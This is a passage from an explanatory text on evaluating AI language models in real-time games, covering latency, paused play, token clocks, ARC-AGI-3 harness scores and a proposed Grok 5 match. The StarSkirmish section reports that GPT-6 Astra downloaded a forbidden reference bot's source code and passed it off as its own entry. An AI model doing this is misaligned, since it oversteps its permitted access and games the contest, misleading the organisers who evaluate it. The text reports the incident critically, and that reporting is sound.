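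Researchers can measure transfer by training a trained program and an untrained copy on a new game, and counting how many matches each needs to reach the same standard. If the untrained copy needs 100,000 matches and the trained one 10,000, earlier training has cut the practice needed by 90%. A human beginner might still need only a hundred, so a large reduction doesn't mean the program learns as efficiently as a person. This test would be hard to run on AlphaStar and Five, because each network accepts only descriptions of its own game. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 accept text and images from any game, so researchers can test them on unfamiliar games without rebuilding them.

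## Judging general-purpose models in real-time games

AlphaStar took about a tenth of a second to see a frame and act on it, so its critics wanted DeepMind to slow it down. By contrast, the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 are slow. These large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude, learn from huge amounts of text and images and produce their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many also write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so a single action can take several seconds. When such a model loses a real-time game, it may have decided well but answered too late.

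### What happens during a two-second reply

The original StarCraft runs at 24 frames a second, so a model that takes two seconds to reply gives orders based on a game state that is 48 frames old. In those two seconds, a professional who makes 300 actions a minute carries out ten, and AlphaStar would have received about five observations of the game.

How much this matters depends on how quickly the game changes. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models text descriptions of six simple kinds of game, including Snake and Tetris. Their Snake advances every 667 milliseconds, so the snake moves about three steps during a two-second reply. Even a reply that takes less than a second can come too late. In one game, a model chose to turn left, which was safe when it saw the board. The snake moved down during the 824 milliseconds the model took to answer, and the turn then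 led it into a fatal decoy.

Firoiu and colleagues' Smash Bros. program predicted ahead, but this is harder for a language model because its delay is much longer and varies between replies. In Pan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol took 19 seconds per reply on average, which is about 28 steps of Snake or 455 frames of StarCraft.

### Pausing the game

Researchers can remove the handicap by pausing the game while the model generates its reply. *VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) tests models on ten video games from the 1990s, giving them only the screen image and a short description of the goal and controls. Three of the games are secret so that nobody can prepare for them. A model's score is the share of each game it completed, averaged over the games. When the games ran without pausing, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 0.48%. In a smaller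 version that pauses for each reply, the best score was 1.6%.

The two best models completed 4.8% of Kirby's Dream Land both live and with pausing, and scored nothing in any other game. Their average score was three times higher with pausing (1.6% against 0.48%) only because that average covers three games and the live average covers ten. Pausing did help somewhat. GPT-4o went from 0% to 4.8% on Kirby, and Zhang and colleagues report that every model got further in the paused games when they scored progress in finer steps. However, each model played each game only once.

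These models replied slowly, but they would have played badly at any speed. Three of the seven public games, including Civilization, don't require quick responses, and the best result in any of them was 0.9%. In a Zelda game, the models located the exit at the bottom of the screen but kept pressing "down" wherever their character stood. In a practice game about dragging a marker along a path, the best model completed one of ten levels.

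By late 2026, pausing the game made a much bigger difference. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) tested models on 100 small visual games, such as entering a code by clicking on keys that drift around the screen. They ran the same games live, slowed down and paused. The middle column below shows how much game time passes during a ten-second reply, though they note that models often take longer to reply.

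| Speed of the game | Game time lost in a ten-second reply | Games GPT-6 Astra passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.63 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | None | 75% |

Astra therefore failed at normal speed mostly because it did not act in time. But when the game runs 64 times slower, a ten-second reply takes about as much game time as a human reaction, and Astra still did worse than with the game paused. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some of the games stay difficult for Astra as long as anything keeps moving.

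One of the paper's authors also played 20 of the games live, without having seen them before, and passed nine. With so few games, the author's true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%, but even the bottom of that range is well above Astra's 9%. Astra's 75% pass rate in paused games doesn't show that it makes better decisions than the author, who played without pauses. Copies of Astra wrote and checked the games, so the games may suit Astra better than they suit people or other models.

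*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 people on the same live tasks as the models. In 20 game tasks, people succeeded in 72.0% of attempts and the best model in 31.7%. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, while the models took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. But in 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, Astra succeeded in 52.2% of attempts and people in only 7.3%. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand unfamiliar rules. Models can therefore outperform people under time limits when a task involves a lot of reading and few actions.

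### Separating the model from its hardware

A live score depends partly on the computers that run the model, since the same model answers sooner on faster ones. To remove this effect, Tang and colleagues also used a clock that advances according to how many tokens the model generates:

delay in simulated seconds = tokens generated / 64

On the token clock, a 128-token answer counts as two seconds, whatever hardware produced it. The idea resembles the 2011 proposal to measure a program's time in processor instructions. Claude Opus 5 passed 70% of the tasks with the game paused, 30% on the token clock and 14% live. Slow servers may explain why it did worse live than on the token clock, but the drop from 70% to 30% came from the length of its answers.

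Users can set how much reasoning a model does before it answers. When the game paused for the models to reason, more reasoning helped all six that Tang and colleagues compared. On the token clock, it lowered Claude Opus 5's score from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. These are differences of six or seven tasks out of 50, so some of each may be luck. Extra reasoning can hurt by making a model miss a deadline. In a game of Gomoku (five in a row) with ten seconds per move, the deadline appeared in Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning, but the model then spent 12.5 seconds rechecking coordinates and ran out of time.

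A good player thinks for longer when there is time and acts at once when there isn't. A paused game doesn't test whether a player can judge when to stop thinking. Tang and colleagues had another model sort 2,326 failed live attempts by cause. It attributed 19% to misjudging how long to think and another 13% to acting when the player should have waited, or waiting when it should have acted.

Fast answers alone are not enough either. The quickest model in Pan and colleagues' games answered in a quarter of a second but averaged only 7.42 on a scale where 100 means reaching a set target. Jev, a model that only chooses between listed options, took about half a second per reply and averaged 13.51, while the much slower GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51. No model averaged more than 16.62. When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol beat Jev in five of the six kinds of game.

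The delay matters less when both players are slow. *OmniGameArena* (2026) tests models in games they play alone or against each other. When the game clock kept running during their replies, all four models did worse in a shooting game, with GPT-5.5 declining the most. In matches between two models, the delay lowered scores and made draws more common, but it mostly didn't change which model was better. Matches between language models can therefore produce a sensible ranking without showing whether any of them could keep up with a person.

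Success in a paused game is evidence that a model makes good decisions, but not that it can win in real time. To show that the model decides better than people, researchers would have to give people the same pauses. If a model won in real time while taking several seconds per action, the win would be evidence of both good decisions and the ability to win live, as long as the model had no offsetting advantage in precision or view. A real-time loss is hard to interpret unless researchers repeat the same game with pauses.

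### Games that wait for each move

ARC-AGI-3, a test the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games that advance only when the player makes a move, so there is no clock to pause. It succeeds the coloured-grid puzzles that Chollet based on his definition of intelligence. The player starts without knowing the rules or the goal and has to discover them by trying things.

Discovering a game's rules and acting in time are separate difficulties. Aggarwal and Welleck tested GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, on live games with unfamiliar controls. Luna passed 11.3% when it had to work out the rules and 16.2% when it was given a rulebook, so it could evidently use some rules it had failed to discover.

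ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by how many actions it needs compared with people. The rule published at launch squares this ratio, so a model that takes ten times as many actions as the human benchmark gets 1% for that level instead of 10%. This penalises a model that solves games by trying everything, but a model loses no points for the time it spends thinking before each action.

According to the foundation, people can solve all the games. The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% in the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In the March version, the best score was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The scoring penalises wasted actions, so Claude could have finished more than one game in 200 and still scored 0.50%.

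Six months later, the foundation gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The difference comes from the harness, the code that shows the model the game, passes on its actions and manages the record of what has happened. The 62.7% is from the Standard harness, which doesn't favour any company's models, and the 99.9% is from the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing that record.

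The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, which is sensible because another model might also have scored higher with a harness designed for it. The 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do with the best available support. The 37-point gap between the two scores doesn't represent progress over time.

A harness can also do part of the player's work. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed Pokémon Blue in a public project that gave it pathfinding tools, hints about the game and sometimes direct instructions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the same model only the screen and basic instructions for Pokémon Crystal, a similar game, it didn't reach the first checkpoint. Help managing a record of past moves is more general than hints about one game, so Astra's 99.9% is better evidence of ability than Gemini's completion of Pokémon Blue.

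OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that the test could no longer measure improvement. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached artificial general intelligence. The score is better evidence of progress towards general intelligence than a StarCraft win would be, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are unfamiliar and a player has to learn them in few actions. But unlike Chollet's formula, the score does not account for a model's built-in knowledge or its earlier practice, which might include many similar games.

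A high score is evidence that a model explores an unfamiliar game without wasting many actions. It also doesn't show that the model can win real-time games. Astra, for example, got 9% in Aggarwal and Welleck's live games.

### Having the model write the player

A slow model can also write a fast program to play for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run code during their live games, its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. In the game with drifting keys, its script found each key by comparing images and clicked on it within 200 milliseconds. Code helped much less in versions of the games that didn't require quick action, raising the pass rate from 66% to 74%.

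Pan and colleagues had a slow model write instructions instead of code. Between games, GPT-6.1-sol studied Jev's failures, tried corrections with the game paused, and wrote rules for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average in games set aside for testing rose from 13.51 to 24.19, without help from GPT-6.1-sol during play. This resembles how people practice, first working something out slowly and later doing it quickly.

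The StarSkirmish contest applies the idea to full matches of the original StarCraft. Each model has an hour to write a C++ bot that must play Protoss on one of three maps, according to IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026). In early October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 took part in an event called Hillclimb, where their bots had to beat increasingly difficult opponents. Bauer explains in *GPT-6 Astra schummelt bei StarCraft-Experiment und kopiert einfach einen bestehenden Bot* that the models could practise against established bots but not read their source code.

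Astra's bot struggled all day against Claude's bot and the human-written bot Pluto. Astra then downloaded the code of Stardust, the contest's top reference opponent. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote Stardust, which had won at least two tournaments. Several journalists reported the incident, including Lane (2026) in *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. Bauer writes that Astra built Stardust's code into its own work, while Adnkronos' *GPT-6 Astra perde a StarCraft e, per vincere, decide di barare* reports that Astra ran Stardust in place of its own bot.

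The organiser, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's code to an earlier version and let it continue. A few hours later, he said the repaired bot could beat top-level entrants, according to IT之家, which gave no win rate. Adnkronos puts Astra and Claude practically level in the standings, both below Stardust. Both reports could be right, since a bot can beat some strong opponents and still rank below the strongest.

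If nobody had noticed the download, Astra's later wins would have reflected Nielsen's skill. Organisers of such contests therefore need to check where the code came from before interpreting a result. They could also block internet access while the models work.

StarSkirmish tests programming and knowledge of StarCraft. A model's response time doesn't affect a match, because the bot plays without the model. Both sides play at machine speed, but a bot's win over a person would need the same corrections as AlphaStar's wins over MaNa.

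Success at StarSkirmish supports the claim that a model can win, but only against the bots in the contest. It is weaker evidence that the model makes good decisions, because a bot may win by controlling its units better. It is also some evidence of general intelligence, because programming is useful for far more than StarCraft and the models have only an hour. However, the models were probably trained on a lot of writing about StarCraft, and perhaps on the code of some bots. A newly invented game would better test whether they can work out a strategy for themselves.

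*LLM Skirmish* describes a similar contest in which Claude Opus 4.5 won 85 of its 100 matches. The contest is based on Screeps, a real-time strategy game in which human players also write code to control their units. A person and a model could therefore compete at Screeps without any difference in hand speed. They would still write code at different speeds, so a fair match would need a generous deadline.

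### Grok 5 against T1

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match between Grok 5, a planned model from his company xAI, and T1, the reigning world champions at League of Legends. The game is played in real time by two teams of five, much like Dota 2. Musk described the match as a step towards testing progress in artificial general intelligence, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*. Under his terms, Grok 5 would watch a monitor through a camera with no better than 20/20 vision, and would react and click no faster than a professional player.

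T1 replied that it was ready. Its best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok (Faker), later discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go player who lost to AlphaGo. Lee Sedol warned that the match would be extremely dangerous for Faker without limits on the AI, because people react with a delay and AI does not. Faker said that both sides would agree on a limit. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的* reports that he thought the match would be meaningless if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds, and that he wanted judgement and positioning to decide it.

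Lee Sedol's warning fits AlphaStar better than the language models of 2026. A rule limiting Grok 5 to a professional's reaction speed makes no difference if the model needs several seconds per action. xAI would first have to make it fast enough to play, perhaps by training a smaller model on League of Legends or having Grok 5 write a program to control the characters. The resulting player might have little in common with the general-purpose model, even if it were still called Grok 5.

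The terms limit Grok 5's view, reaction time and click speed, which is more than DeepMind limited in AlphaStar's matches against TLO and MaNa. They don't cover how accurately Grok 5 may click or whether five copies of it could share everything they see, as OpenAI Five's heroes nearly did. They also leave open how many games the teams would play and which characters they could choose.

International Business Times reported in April 2026 that the match had no confirmed date, and by early October apparently no one had reported that it had taken place. If Grok 5 won a long enough series under Musk's terms, the result would support the claim that it can win. If the rules also limited accuracy and communication, the result would be good evidence that it made better decisions. Whether the result was evidence of general intelligence would depend on how much League of Legends Grok 5 had practised,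 and on whether the same model could then learn another game as quickly as a person.
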